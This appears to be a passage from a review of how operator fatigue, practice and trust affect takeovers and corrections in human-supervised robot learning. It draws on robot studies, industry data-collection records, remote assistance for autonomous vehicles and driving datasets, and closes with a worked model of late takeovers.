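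People still helped more often than they hindered. The human's action had a higher estimated value than the action the robot would have taken in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on how the researchers grouped the data, so at the low end the human's action was better only slightly more than half the time.

Both scores depend on a reference policy that may favor a different way of doing the task, and backing away to try a new grasp can look like negative progress. The first score is also a ratio, so two wasted steps affect it far more when the goal is two steps away than when it is fifty steps away. If a robot learns grasping before insertion, takeovers late in the session will cluster near the end of the task, where small errors produce bad scores. An operator's average could then get worse over that time even if their skill has not changed.

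Taking over can be even harder when the robot is humanoid. In *ROVE*, a humanoid robot with dexterous hands put bread into a toaster and erased a whiteboard. Supervision took two people. A supervisor watched for trouble and paused the robot. A second person, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, then matched their posture and hand position to the robot's before the supervisor gave them control.

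When they began an intervention, even highly skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time getting used to the robot's pose. The researchers therefore split each intervention into an adaptation stage, which lasts until the operator starts to make real progress, and a recovery stage. They trained the robot to prefer the more useful stretches of behavior instead of copying everything the operator did. Over three rounds of training, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. A robot that copied every intervention often hesitated too, and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

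*ROVE* says that operators of simpler arms can usually make smooth corrections with a SpaceMouse. The scores from Teegavarapu and colleagues make this doubtful, since their participants used a SpaceMouse to control an ordinary arm with a gripper.

The two stages would be useful for studying fatigue. If adaptation takes longer late in a session, the operator is having more trouble picking up the robot's motion. If recovery gets worse, the operator's skill or care may have declined. But the researchers removed from their recordings the pause between the robot stopping and the human taking control, so the edited data can't be used to measure how long operators took to get ready.

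### Operator hours and what they produced

*Mulligan* comes closest to the workload of a long real-world training campaign. A robot arm learned to put a pen into a holder, thread a nut onto a peg and press a rope into two clips. The operator first recorded 100 demonstrations for each task. Five rounds of practice followed, each with 50 supervised episodes (100 for the rope task). The researchers retrained the robot only between rounds.

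At the start of each episode, the operator placed the objects according to a diagram, then watched and took over if necessary. After a bad mistake, the operator could also put everything back and demonstrate the whole task from the same starting position, because a demonstration shows the robot how to avoid dropping a nut, while a correction teaches it how to pick up one it has dropped.

The method chooses starting positions where the robot recently failed, then fills the rest of the round with positions far from any it has tried. The researchers compared this with random starting positions. Their full system also used a learned estimate of value to pick among the robot's possible actions in later rounds. The versions alternated within a session, and the operator didn't know which one was running.

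The researchers didn't log operator hours, but they could time one session from when its files were saved. Its 200 rope episodes took about 5.2 hours of active work, and the recordings contain only 104 minutes of robot motion. On average, an episode took about 94 seconds, and the robot was moving for 31 of them. The operator spent most of the rest placing objects, resetting the scene or pausing.

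If that ratio holds for the other tasks, the rest of the campaign can be converted into rough hours:

| Task | Recorded robot time | Estimated hours of work | Final success, random starts | Final success, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen into holder | 458 minutes | 23 | 42% | 76% |
| Nut onto peg | 351 minutes | 18 | 62% | 72% |
| Rope into two clips | 566 minutes | 28 | 18% | 34% |

The recorded times cover practice in which the full system chose the starting positions, plus tests of all the versions, during which nobody intervened. In the final round, only the improvement with the pen is statistically clear. When the researchers pooled all the rounds, choosing the starting positions helped on all three tasks.

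Human and robot together completed 98% of the 1,009 practice episodes that the robot started. This is compatible with the poor scores for corrections in the simulated study, because an operator can waste a lot of motion and still get the nut onto the peg. The completion rate would also be a poor test for fatigue. It is so close to 100% that corrections could become much clumsier before the rate fell.

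The 5.2-hour session is far longer than the other runs described here. It was also much more varied than watching a screen, because the operator got up or reached over to rearrange the scene every minute and a half. Rearranging the scene may have kept the operator alert, or added physical fatigue to mental fatigue. Robot time understates the operator's working time by a factor of three.

### Why fewer interventions don't prove fatigue

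*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* describes HiRe-MoMa, a method for training a wheeled robot with two arms. A single operator supervised runs of 25 to 40 minutes, controlling the robot for roughly 15–20% of time steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

An operator who was gradually losing concentration could produce the same drop in interventions. In this case, though, the robot clearly improved, with its average success rate across three tasks rising from 39% to 75%. The same operator also supervised weaker training methods, without knowing which was which, and intervened more often with those over comparable training times. If tiredness alone had caused the drop, it should have been about as steep with every method.

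But this doesn't rule out a smaller effect of fatigue on top of the robot's improvement. Suppose a robot fails in 30% of attempts early in a session, and the operator takes over in 90% of the failing attempts and 5% of the good ones, or 30.5% of all attempts. Later the robot fails in only 5% of attempts. An operator who is as alert as before will take over in 9.3% of all attempts. A tired operator who takes over in only 60% of failing attempts and 3% of good ones will take over in 5.9%.

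Both operators show a large drop, but we can't tell from the log which one was tired. An alert operator would also reach 5.9% if the robot failed in 1% of attempts. Researchers have to measure the robot's real failure rate separately from interventions, because operators sometimes step in on attempts that would have succeeded. *Mulligan* does this by testing the robot without interventions after each round.

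On HiRe-MoMa's hardest task, carrying bread from one table to another, the robot still scored only 40% after training. Interventions can be rare even when failures are common. If they became as rare on this task as on the others, the operator was leaving many failures alone. Leaving them alone might have been sensible, since the researchers blame most of the remaining failures on hardware limits that small corrections couldn't overcome, including wheels that began to stick after long use. Robots, like operators, can get worse during a session, so an operator who intervenes more often may be responding to a worn or overheated machine.

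People who train software agents by praising or criticizing them also give less feedback over time, and less of it is positive, according to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021). The survey discusses this under user fatigue, but it also cites evidence that people stop giving feedback once the agent has learned the task, and that they praise it less as it adopts their strategies.

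MacGlashan and colleagues called such feedback policy-dependent in 2017, because people judge an action partly by how the agent has been behaving. According to the survey, they found that people give more positive feedback when they notice the agent improving. Feedback can still taper off in the same session, since a trainer may praise a new skill warmly and stop mentioning it once it is routine. MacGlashan's team built a learning algorithm, COACH, on the idea that feedback compares an action with the agent's usual behavior. If so, a trainer may stop giving feedback because there is nothing left to teach.

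The number of optional demonstrations in *Mulligan* is ambiguous in the same way. In the nut task, the operator recorded 17 in the first round and 9 in the last. The robot may have improved and made fewer mistakes that called for a demonstration, but a tired operator might also have skipped some, because each one requires resetting the scene and doing the whole task by hand.

### How to separate the causes

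None of these five robot studies breaks down takeover delay or correction quality by time on task. Five papers are a small sample, and other work from 2025 or 2026 may include such an analysis. Meanwhile, the four main explanations for a change during a session make different predictions:

| Explanation | The same failure, early and late | After a real break | A fresh operator joins late |
|---|---|---|---|
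| Fatigue | Later takeovers, more misses | The operator recovers | The newcomer responds sooner |
| Practice | Cleaner corrections, and more waiting when the robot can recover | Little change | The newcomer is clumsier and steps in too readily |
| Growing trust | Later takeovers at steps the robot has been doing well | Little change | The newcomer checks those steps more often |
| A better robot | No change | No change | Both operators intervene rarely |

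The cleanest way to test the first prediction is to show operators the same failures at different times. In a simulator, researchers could save several failing attempts and insert them into the session at minutes 10, 50 and 90, in a different order for each operator. CSIRO used recorded runs in a similar way to compare people. The operator would take over from an identical situation each time, so researchers could compare corrections as well as delays. The test needs human-gated control, because in a robot-gated system such as ThriftyDAgger, the robot's request for help would alert the operator to the failure.

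Researchers can't reproduce a failure exactly on a real robot, but they can stop the robot from improving. *Mulligan* already does this within each round, so if takeovers become slower between the first and last episodes of a round, the robot's learning can't be the reason. Researchers would need to shuffle the starting positions, because the hard ones might otherwise all come at the start or end of the round. They could also choose starting positions that keep failures about equally common as the robot improves from round to round. The operator would then have less chance to build up trust in the robot and less idle time.

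Practice is harder to remove, because every minute of a session adds to it. Researchers could train operators until they stop improving before the experiment begins. They could also use several sessions on different days. Five minutes into the second session, an operator has more practice than at the ninetieth minute of the first, but is fresh again. With enough operators and sessions, a regression could then estimate the separate effects:

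log(takeover delay) = operator's baseline + b₁ × minutes since the last break + b₂ × total hours of practice + b₃ × robot's recent success rate + b₄ × type of failure

Here b₁ is the estimate of fatigue and b₂ the estimate of practice. The third term, b₃, is a proxy for trust, since people's trust depends largely on what they have just watched the robot do. The last term accounts for changes in the failures as the robot learns. In a single session without breaks, time since the last break and total practice rise together, so no analysis could separate b₁ from b₂. The regression also has to include the failures that the operator missed.

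HiRe-MoMa had one operator, and one of the *Mulligan* researchers collected most of that study's demonstrations and corrections. Thousands of takeovers by one person can show that this person slowed down, but measuring how common that is requires more operators.

Fatigue and practice could also bias comparisons between learning methods. In a second experiment, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two tasks. Each person's 12 runs totaled 120,000 steps, or more than three hours of robot motion at ten steps a second. Unless the order varied from person to person, operators were most practiced, and perhaps most tired, when they supervised the last method.

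Their first experiment might already contain some of the missing evidence. The reference policies give an estimate of when each stall began, so takeover delay could be measured from that point. They also provide a single standard for scoring corrections throughout each run. The researchers could compare stalls of similar length and task stage from early and late in each run. Runs lasted about 14 minutes, so this comparison would test for an early decline in performance, and laboratory observers' performance drops most in that early period. If the researchers recorded the order of each person's three tasks, they could also compare the first run with the third.

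## Records from robot data collection and remote operation

Companies now pay people to control or watch robots for whole working days, far longer than most sessions in the user studies. The companies record much of what these people do but publish little of it.

### Comfort, practice and detours at AgiBot

The most detailed public account comes from AgiBot, a Chinese humanoid robot maker. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), its Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team draws on more than 200,000 hours of people controlling robots to record demonstrations. These operators steer the whole time instead of waiting for a robot to fail, so their work is better evidence about corrections than about monitoring.

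The team timed how long operators worked before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions with each of three displays. It excluded two outliers for the 3D screen and two for the virtual-reality headset. All four were unusually short sessions, so excluding them raised both averages:

| Display | Published average before discomfort | Average of all nine sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 2D screen | 62 minutes | 62 minutes |
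| 3D screen | 63 minutes | 54 minutes |
| VR headset | 19 minutes | 16 minutes |

With every session included, the 3D screen does somewhat worse than the 2D screen. Either way, the headset does much worse than both screens, but nine sessions are too few to show whether people get used to it.

A ninety-minute training run would outlast most of the 2D-screen sessions, which had a standard deviation of 14 minutes. The test measured only discomfort, not attention or the quality of corrections. In laboratory experiments on long watches, most of the decline in attention comes in the first half hour, when people at a screen would usually still be comfortable. Someone with a sore neck might also keep working accurately. The one-hour figure is a rough guide to when people will want a break, but a poor guide to how long they can supervise safely.

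Operators improved with practice. Six who worked at 2D screens started at roughly 180 to 400 successful items per effective hour and reached 790 to 1,030 five to seven weeks later, 2 to 4.5 times their starting rates. According to the company's logs, beginners tend to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators more often move several at once.

Gains this large can hide fatigue. An operator whose output triples over 30 working days improves by an average of 3.7% a day. If that operator also loses 3.7% to tiredness between morning and afternoon, the day's output could look level. The measure can also miss fatigue because it counts a success however roundabout the motion was, and because "effective" hours may leave out the pauses that a tired person takes.

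Roundabout motions matter because robots copy them. The team trained four policies to move blocks with two arms, using 100 demonstrations for each. It replaced some clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours and moved the robot's wrists 33% farther on average.

| Share of demonstrations with detours | Wrist path in the demonstrations | Wrist path of the trained robot | Time the robot needed |
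|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 32.6 s |

Between the first row and the last, the robot's path length increased by about 90% as much as the demonstrations' did. Its jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, increased by only 45% as much. Shaky demonstrations may therefore harm the policy less than demonstrations with detours. Even when only a fifth of the demonstrations had detours, the robot took 13% longer.

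The experiment covers one task and one kind of policy. The team blames the detours on awkward controls, limited reach and delayed video, and doesn't attribute them to tired operators. If fatigue also makes people take longer routes, the robot would presumably learn those too.

Familiarity with a task can make the data worse even when the operator is rested. In another experiment, the team put a block outside the robot's initial camera view and had operators pick it up with the nearer hand. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy trained on their demonstrations chose the correct hand in all 30 trials, but it did so only 53% of the time when they already knew where the block was and reached straight for it. An operator who has done a task three hundred times may well reach without making the robot look first.

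### Eight hours of the same task

Fernando Flores of Encord, a San Francisco startup, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). After each pour, he empties the mug back into the pot by hand, and he repeats the task hundreds of times. He says the repetition can be uncomfortable but becomes second nature. A colleague plugs cables into penny-sized sockets all day.

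Flores still spills often, and he deletes the record each time. This makes sense for Encord, which sells clean demonstrations, but it removes some of the best evidence of fatigue. If his spills doubled from one pour in twenty to one in ten during the afternoon, the saved data would show only about 5% fewer successes per hour. The times of the deleted attempts would be better evidence of fatigue than the data Encord sells.

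Other reports describe similar repetition on a larger scale. A project leader quoted in eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* says trainers may repeat one action up to tens of thousands of times. By the end of 2025, China had set up more than 40 state-backed centers for this work. A center in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to People's Daily's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). If all 40 work an eight-hour day, each produces an average of about 500 pieces, or one a minute.

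Hundreds of young workers at a Shanghai-based company spend their days in VR headsets and exoskeletons, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026). AgiBot's operators typically reported discomfort after less than 20 minutes in a headset. The workers may have adapted, take frequent breaks, or carry on while uncomfortable, and each would affect the data differently.

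The people who do this work are also a selected group. The Wuhan trainers are just over 20 years old on average. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla was advertising for data collectors who were between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 11 and could walk for more than seven hours a day in a motion-capture suit. Anyone who finds the job unbearable can leave, so the experienced operators in a company's records are probably those who tolerate it best. Their results may overstate how well a graduate student would manage in a long laboratory session.

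Sleepiness could become a bigger problem as centers extend their hours. China Daily (2026) reports that the robotics company Joyful Embodied plans a round-the-clock site in Fujian. If the site gives the night shift different tasks or less experienced staff, simply comparing day and night data will not isolate the effect of tiredness.

### Watching shop robots from Manila

Most of these workers control a robot continuously, but Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* describes a job in Manila that is closer to supervising a robot that has nearly finished learning. About 60 people monitor robots that restock shelves in Tokyo shops, and they step in about 4% of the time. The robots' maker, Telexistence, is supplying data from its workers to a startup that builds fully autonomous robots.

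When a robot drops a can, a worker may put on a VR headset and use joysticks to recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Putting on the headset adds to the takeover delay no matter how alert the worker is, but workers avoid long stretches in it. If 4% refers to the share of an eight-hour shift spent in control, it comes to about 19 minutes, spread over the day.

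Network delay between Manila and Tokyo could make a rested operator seem tired. In AgiBot's simulator, people took about 13 seconds to bring a robot's gripper to a target 2 centimeters across. An extra 200 milliseconds of delay increased this to about 26 seconds, because people overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and corrected again. If a connection slows down at a busy hour, every operator's corrections will get worse at that time. A useful log would therefore have to include the network delay at each takeover.

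### Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

Driverless cars and trucks sometimes get advice from remote assistants in a control center, for example when a road is unexpectedly closed. The vehicle usually sends a request, so the assistants don't have to notice every problem themselves. Most also can't steer the vehicle, though Tesla's assistants can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Remote assistants' records are therefore more useful for studying decisions under fatigue than for studying missed failures or clumsy corrections.

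In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work, including how long shifts last and how the companies manage fatigue. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day or night shifts at the trucking company Aurora. Assistants alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, averaging 42 hours a week. They must leave their workstations during breaks, but the letter doesn't specify how often breaks occur. Aurora trains assistants to manage fatigue, lets them take time off for it, and says it does not punish them for reporting it.

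Under the stricter schedule in May Mobility's reply, assistants take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus half an hour for lunch, which leaves six hours and 55 minutes of active work a day. Before each shift, they report on a questionnaire whether they are well rested, and a manager checks that they are fit to work. Unlike participants in the four-hour drone simulations, they must keep their phones out of reach and can't browse the web. May Mobility doesn't report whether these rules improve performance, so its schedule is a precedent for robot laboratories but not evidence that working 75 minutes between breaks is safe.

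Nuro describes a fatigue program with "proactive and reactive measures" but gives no figures. Motional's letter covers training and drug use without stating a shift length or break rule. There were no federal standards for remote assistance when Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* in March 2026, so Aurora and May Mobility could choose very different schedules for similar work.

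All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help their vehicles. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the job is frantic or dull. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or one for every 43 cars. At that ratio, an assistant would be busy about 70% of the time if each car needed a minute of help every hour, but only 7% of the time if each car needed a minute every ten hours.

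Accident reports don't provide the missing information. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether network delay played a part, but not how long the assistant had been working. One incident also couldn't establish a pattern.

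The companies could look for effects of fatigue in their own records. May Mobility keeps a database of its remote assistants' interactions and records their screens for the whole shift. But its sensible policy of removing anyone who seems too tired would bias the analysis. Suppose ten assistants each make good decisions 95% of the time when fresh. By the sixth hour, five have dropped to 85%, and their manager sends them home. The average for the seventh hour returns to 95% because only the five who haven't tired are still working. To avoid this, analysts would have to follow the same people over time and include the hours just before each one stopped.

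The work also changes over longer periods. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% did, because the cars had become better at driving around them. An assistant who takes longer today may be slower because the cases are harder. Motional also says routes approved by its assistants can become training data, so a tired assistant's poor judgment could affect how the cars drive later, much as a poor correction can affect a robot arm.

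### Takeovers on real roads

Drivers of cars with assistance systems have to watch for trouble without waiting for a request to take over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers over 2,585 drives. Each has a 20-second recording of the road, the car's motion and the driver's inputs, centered on the moment the assistance system switched off. Their main analysis uses 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in a lane or following another car, and excludes those that led into a planned turn, lane change or stop.

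They measured danger by time to collision, the time left before the cars would touch if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap between the cars / closing speed

A driver who is 20 meters behind another car and closing at 5 meters per second would hit it in four seconds at that speed. If the driver brakes and is closing at 4 meters per second when the gap is 12 meters, the time to collision has fallen to three seconds even though the driver has reacted.

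Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged, so the logged handover was often later than their first response.

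Similarly, an operator at a robot's workbench who grabs the knob while a part is jammed may need another second to stop the arm from pressing. Researchers studying the effects of fatigue should therefore record the delay before the takeover and also the peak force or the distance a part slips after it. They should also record the operator's first movement separately from the moment the software gives up control.

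A 20-second recording doesn't show how long someone has been driving, but the dataset identifies each drive and gives the time of each takeover. Each drive has about six takeovers on average, so researchers could compare early ones with late ones. They would have to allow for the route, because drivers often begin and end a trip on busier streets than they use in the middle.

The dataset contains only takeovers, so it can't show problems drivers missed altogether. The drivers also had to install extra software in their cars or take part in the researchers' own recordings, so they are unlikely to be typical.

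### Longer runs of the same label

People who label data for AI systems leave a simpler record, with a time for every decision. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students did the work in a training round and seven batches over about ten weeks.

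Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. They also gave the same label in longer runs, which averaged 1.4–1.5 labels in training and 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was most consistent for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were labeling without much thought.

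Runs can also lengthen because the material has changed. If labels come in random order and label i makes up a share pᵢ of the total, then:

average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

In the final dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the average run of identical labels would be 1.6 by chance alone. In a batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be 1.85 even if every label were chosen carefully. The longer runs are suggestive, but they would be stronger evidence if they exceeded the length expected from each batch's own mix of labels.

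The timing of the students' work could also explain why agreement fell. When all three labeled a tweet within a minute, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. They were supposed to work independently, but students who labeled the same tweets at the same time may have been sitting together and talking. Labeling was more spread out in later batches, some of which coincided with university deadlines. The students' speed doesn't establish the cause either, because they sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement stayed high, and were probably just getting used to the task.

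The same misleading pattern could appear when an operator marks each robot attempt as a success or a failure. Even if the operator judges every attempt correctly, the average run of identical labels is 2 when the robot succeeds half the time and 10.5 when it succeeds 95% of the time. To check whether the operator was labeling without paying attention, a second person could relabel a sample of early and late attempts from video, in shuffled order and without seeing the original labels.

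## How lapses and delays reach the training data: a worked model

None of the studies and records described so far measures an operator's attention through a session and then tests the robot trained on that operator's corrections. A simple model can link attention to the robot's performance. Its numbers are illustrative, but it helps show which changes in the operator matter most, and for which tasks.

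### Late takeovers at the start and after an hour

Suppose a robot arm lets a memory card tilt in its gripper. Let M be the time from the first visible sign of trouble until nobody can save the attempt. Let T be the takeover delay of an operator who is paying attention, and let p be the chance that the operator is in a lapse that outlasts M. The takeover comes too late if the operator has such a lapse, or is attentive but takes longer than M:

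P(late) = p + (1 − p) × P(T > M)

T varies from one failure to the next. A log-normal distribution suits it because delays can't be negative and a few are much longer than the rest. If the median delay is m and the logarithm of the delay has a standard deviation (the "spread") of 0.4, then:

P(T > M) = 1 − Φ(ln(M/m) / 0.4)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With a median of 0.9 seconds, about two-thirds of delays fall between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds. Now suppose that M is 2 seconds, and that over an hour the operator gets slower and more prone to lapses while the robot gets better:

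| | Start of session | After an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay of an attentive operator | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Chance that an attentive operator takes over 2 s | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Chance of a lapse that outlasts 2 s | 2% | 10% |
| Share of takeovers that are late | 4.3% | 16.1% |
| Robot failures per hour | 60 | 10 |
| Late takeovers per hour | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Lapses cause most of the increase. More frequent lapses alone would have raised the late share to about 12%, while the operator slowing down alone would have raised it to about 9%.

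The share of takeovers that are late nearly quadruples, but the number of late takeovers falls because the robot fails only a sixth as often. That number would have stayed level if failures had fallen only to about 16 an hour, and it would have risen if the robot had improved less. A laboratory that counts broken parts could therefore conclude that supervision is getting safer even though the operator is late in a larger share of takeovers.

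The share of late takeovers matters more for the training data, although its effect depends on which data the robot learns from. If the laboratory pools one hour at each of these rates, about 4 of the 70 takeovers are late, or 6%, because most of the takeovers come from the first hour. If it trains only on recent data, 16% are late. The later failures are probably also the hardest for the robot to unlearn, so a poor correction may do more harm at that stage.

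### How plausible the numbers are

The delays are guesses informed by research on driving. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, test drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a failure alert in Google's cars and 0.84 seconds in Mercedes-Benz's. Those times don't include the time taken to notice the problem. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers needed an average of 2.55 seconds to get into position to drive after a takeover request, with a range of 1.13 to 5.02 seconds. An operator whose hand is already on the knob can skip most of that step.

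If these times are roughly log-normal, their spreads are about 0.58 for Google, 0.87 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.28 for the last group, so a spread of 0.4 is plausible but not cautious. The median matters more than the spread. The Sirius operator took about two seconds to react, and a median that long would make half of an attentive operator's takeovers late in this example. The absolute figures therefore mean little, and the direction of change is more useful.

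There is even less evidence on lapses. In *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, people lapsed on 3% of psychomotor vigilance test trials when rested and on 10% when kept awake for longer. In a second attention task, the figures were 12% and 33%. This suggests that the same person's lapse rate can triple, but the cause was sleepiness rather than time on task, and many of those lapses may have lasted less than two seconds.

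No published study appears to have measured p for operators of learning robots, or how T, measured from the first visible sign of trouble, changes over a session. Most tasks also lack a value for M, though a laboratory could estimate it from recordings of failures that nobody corrected.

The model probably overestimates how well tired operators perform. It ignores lapses that end just before M, which leave almost no time to act. It also treats lapses as unrelated to what the robot is doing. If operators lose attention mainly when the robot has been doing well, the rare failures of a nearly trained robot will coincide with lapses more often than the average lapse rate implies.

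### Which tasks leave too little time

Changing M also changes p, because fewer lapses outlast a longer window. Suppose that each extra second halves the number of lapses that are still going on. The other assumptions stay the same:

| M | Late at the start | Late after an hour | Late per hour, start | Late per hour, after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 93% | 98% | 56 | 9.8 |
| 1 s | 42% | 68% | 25 | 6.8 |
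| 2 s | 4.3% | 16% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 s | 1.1% | 5.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 s | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Fatigue adds about 26 percentage points to the late share when M is one second. It adds only 5 points when M is half a second, because even a fresh operator is nearly always late at that speed, and one point when M is five seconds. Fatigue therefore most affects tasks that a fresh operator can only just manage, such as catching a gripper that is about to release a plate out of line.

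*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars issued a takeover request about half a second before they left their lane. Being more alert would hardly help a driver respond in that time, although one who was watching the road might have noticed the drift before the request.

Stalls, which Teegavarapu and colleagues linked to takeovers, usually have no such deadline. M is then so long that almost no takeover counts as late, but the delay still wastes time and adds useless actions to the robot's records.

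### What a late takeover leaves in the data

When an operator takes over late or not at all, some of the robot's mistakes enter the training data as ordinary behavior. Sirius discards the 15 robot actions before each takeover, or about two seconds' worth. If the operator takes control five seconds after the first sign of trouble, roughly 22 bad actions stay in the data and the robot learns to imitate them. A takeover within one second does much less harm, since it also discards seven or eight good actions but the robot can easily learn without them. If the operator misses the failure altogether, all the bad actions stay in the data.

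Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, warn that imitating a robot's stored actions can reinforce bad habits, even when the attempt succeeded or nobody intervened. Their method, SeRA, keeps the old camera images but replaces the old actions with what later versions of the policy would do, if those versions agree. A tomato-picking robot succeeded 80% of the time when trained this way, compared with 40% when trained on the same corrections but not on the rest of its experience.

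In simulation, SeRA also beat methods that copied the stored actions. This supports the warning, though the experiments didn't vary how late people took over. SeRA also can't repair every missed failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that successive versions of a policy can share an error. This seems especially likely if the operator never corrected it.

A late takeover can also lead to the wrong action being penalized. Some reinforcement-learning systems treat each takeover as a sign that the robot has just done something bad. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 1 for the robot's last action before a takeover. If the robot's grip went wrong three seconds before the operator reacted, the penalty falls on whatever the robot was doing just before the takeover. The algorithm can pass some of the penalty back to earlier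 actions, but it has to infer which of them caused the problem.

Takeover timing varies a lot even without a long session. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is longer than the window in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues list fatigue among the causes of inconsistent timing, but this test doesn't show how much it contributes.

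To tolerate badly timed takeovers, GAINS has the robot learn the range of outcomes that might follow an action, not only the average, and favor actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. The test used a simulator where people chose when to intervene but a trained policy supplied the corrections, so clumsy human motions couldn't affect the result. On the hardest box-moving task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 50% for RLIF, an earlier method that also learns from the timing of takeovers. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of tolerating bad timing, because GAINS also differs from RLIF in other ways.

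*ROVE* tested the timing of the penalty in a different way. It normally applies the penalty once the operator has adapted to the robot's pose and begun to make progress. *ROVE* reports that success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was moved to the moment of takeover and the other settings stayed the same. With twenty trials per policy, that is a difference of three successes, which could easily be chance.

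Late takeovers also change what the robot can learn from corrections. An operator who waits until a car is about to hit a tree shows it how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use this example to argue that late takeovers leave out the small, early corrections that would prevent a crisis. The robot then keeps drifting and needing help. In the worked example, if this left the robot with 20 failures an hour instead of 10, the tired operator would be late 3.2 times an hour, more often than at the start.

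A late takeover can have some value for reinforcement learning. When a robot drops a card and gets no reward, a system such as HIL-SERL can learn from the failure, while the same data would mislead a robot that only imitates. However, someone then has to pick up or replace the card.

### Experiments with delayed help

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether delay harms learning. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using a computer expert that took over once the robot's recent errors added up to more than a threshold:

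take over when the sum of errors over the last w steps > α

A distracted operator corresponds to a high α, because more has to go wrong before the expert reacts. Across three datasets of equal size, the humanoid's reward was 4,165 with low delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with high delays. Its runs also ended early about three times as often with high delays as with low delays.

The result is good evidence that delay alone can harm a robot that learns by imitation, because the datasets were the same size and the computer expert's corrections didn't become clumsier with fatigue. It doesn't show how much harm an extra 0.2 seconds would do, since the researchers set the threshold in units of error rather than time.

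They also had people supervise simulated cars and rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they couldn't prevent. The researchers asked people to tolerate larger mistakes as the car improved, to imitate growing trust. Some delays occurred anyway, because people failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover.

The researchers' method, LfDI, uses these ratings to estimate which actions led to each takeover. On the highway, cars trained with HG-DAgger crashed or otherwise ended the run early 85% of the time, compared with 34% for LfDI. An older method that looks for bad actions in a fixed window before each takeover failed every time. The gap between HG-DAgger and LfDI was smaller on a roundabout (36% against 24%) and at an intersection (45% against 40%). Part of LfDI's advantage on the highway came from extra unsupervised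 driving; without it, LfDI failed 50% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory can recover some of the information lost to late takeovers if it records how late they were.

Delay may disrupt the work before it causes failure. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that carries a load while following a walking person, who slows down or waits in response to the robot's movements. It delayed the person's response by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. Over this range, the share of trips completed changed less than the share in which the robot stalled or lost track of the person.

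In the CARE experiment, the person guides the robot by walking and never takes control, and the robot doesn't learn from the trips, so CARE is not evidence about training data. It does suggest that a laboratory studying tired operators should record stalls and near misses, because the success rate may be slow to change as they tire.

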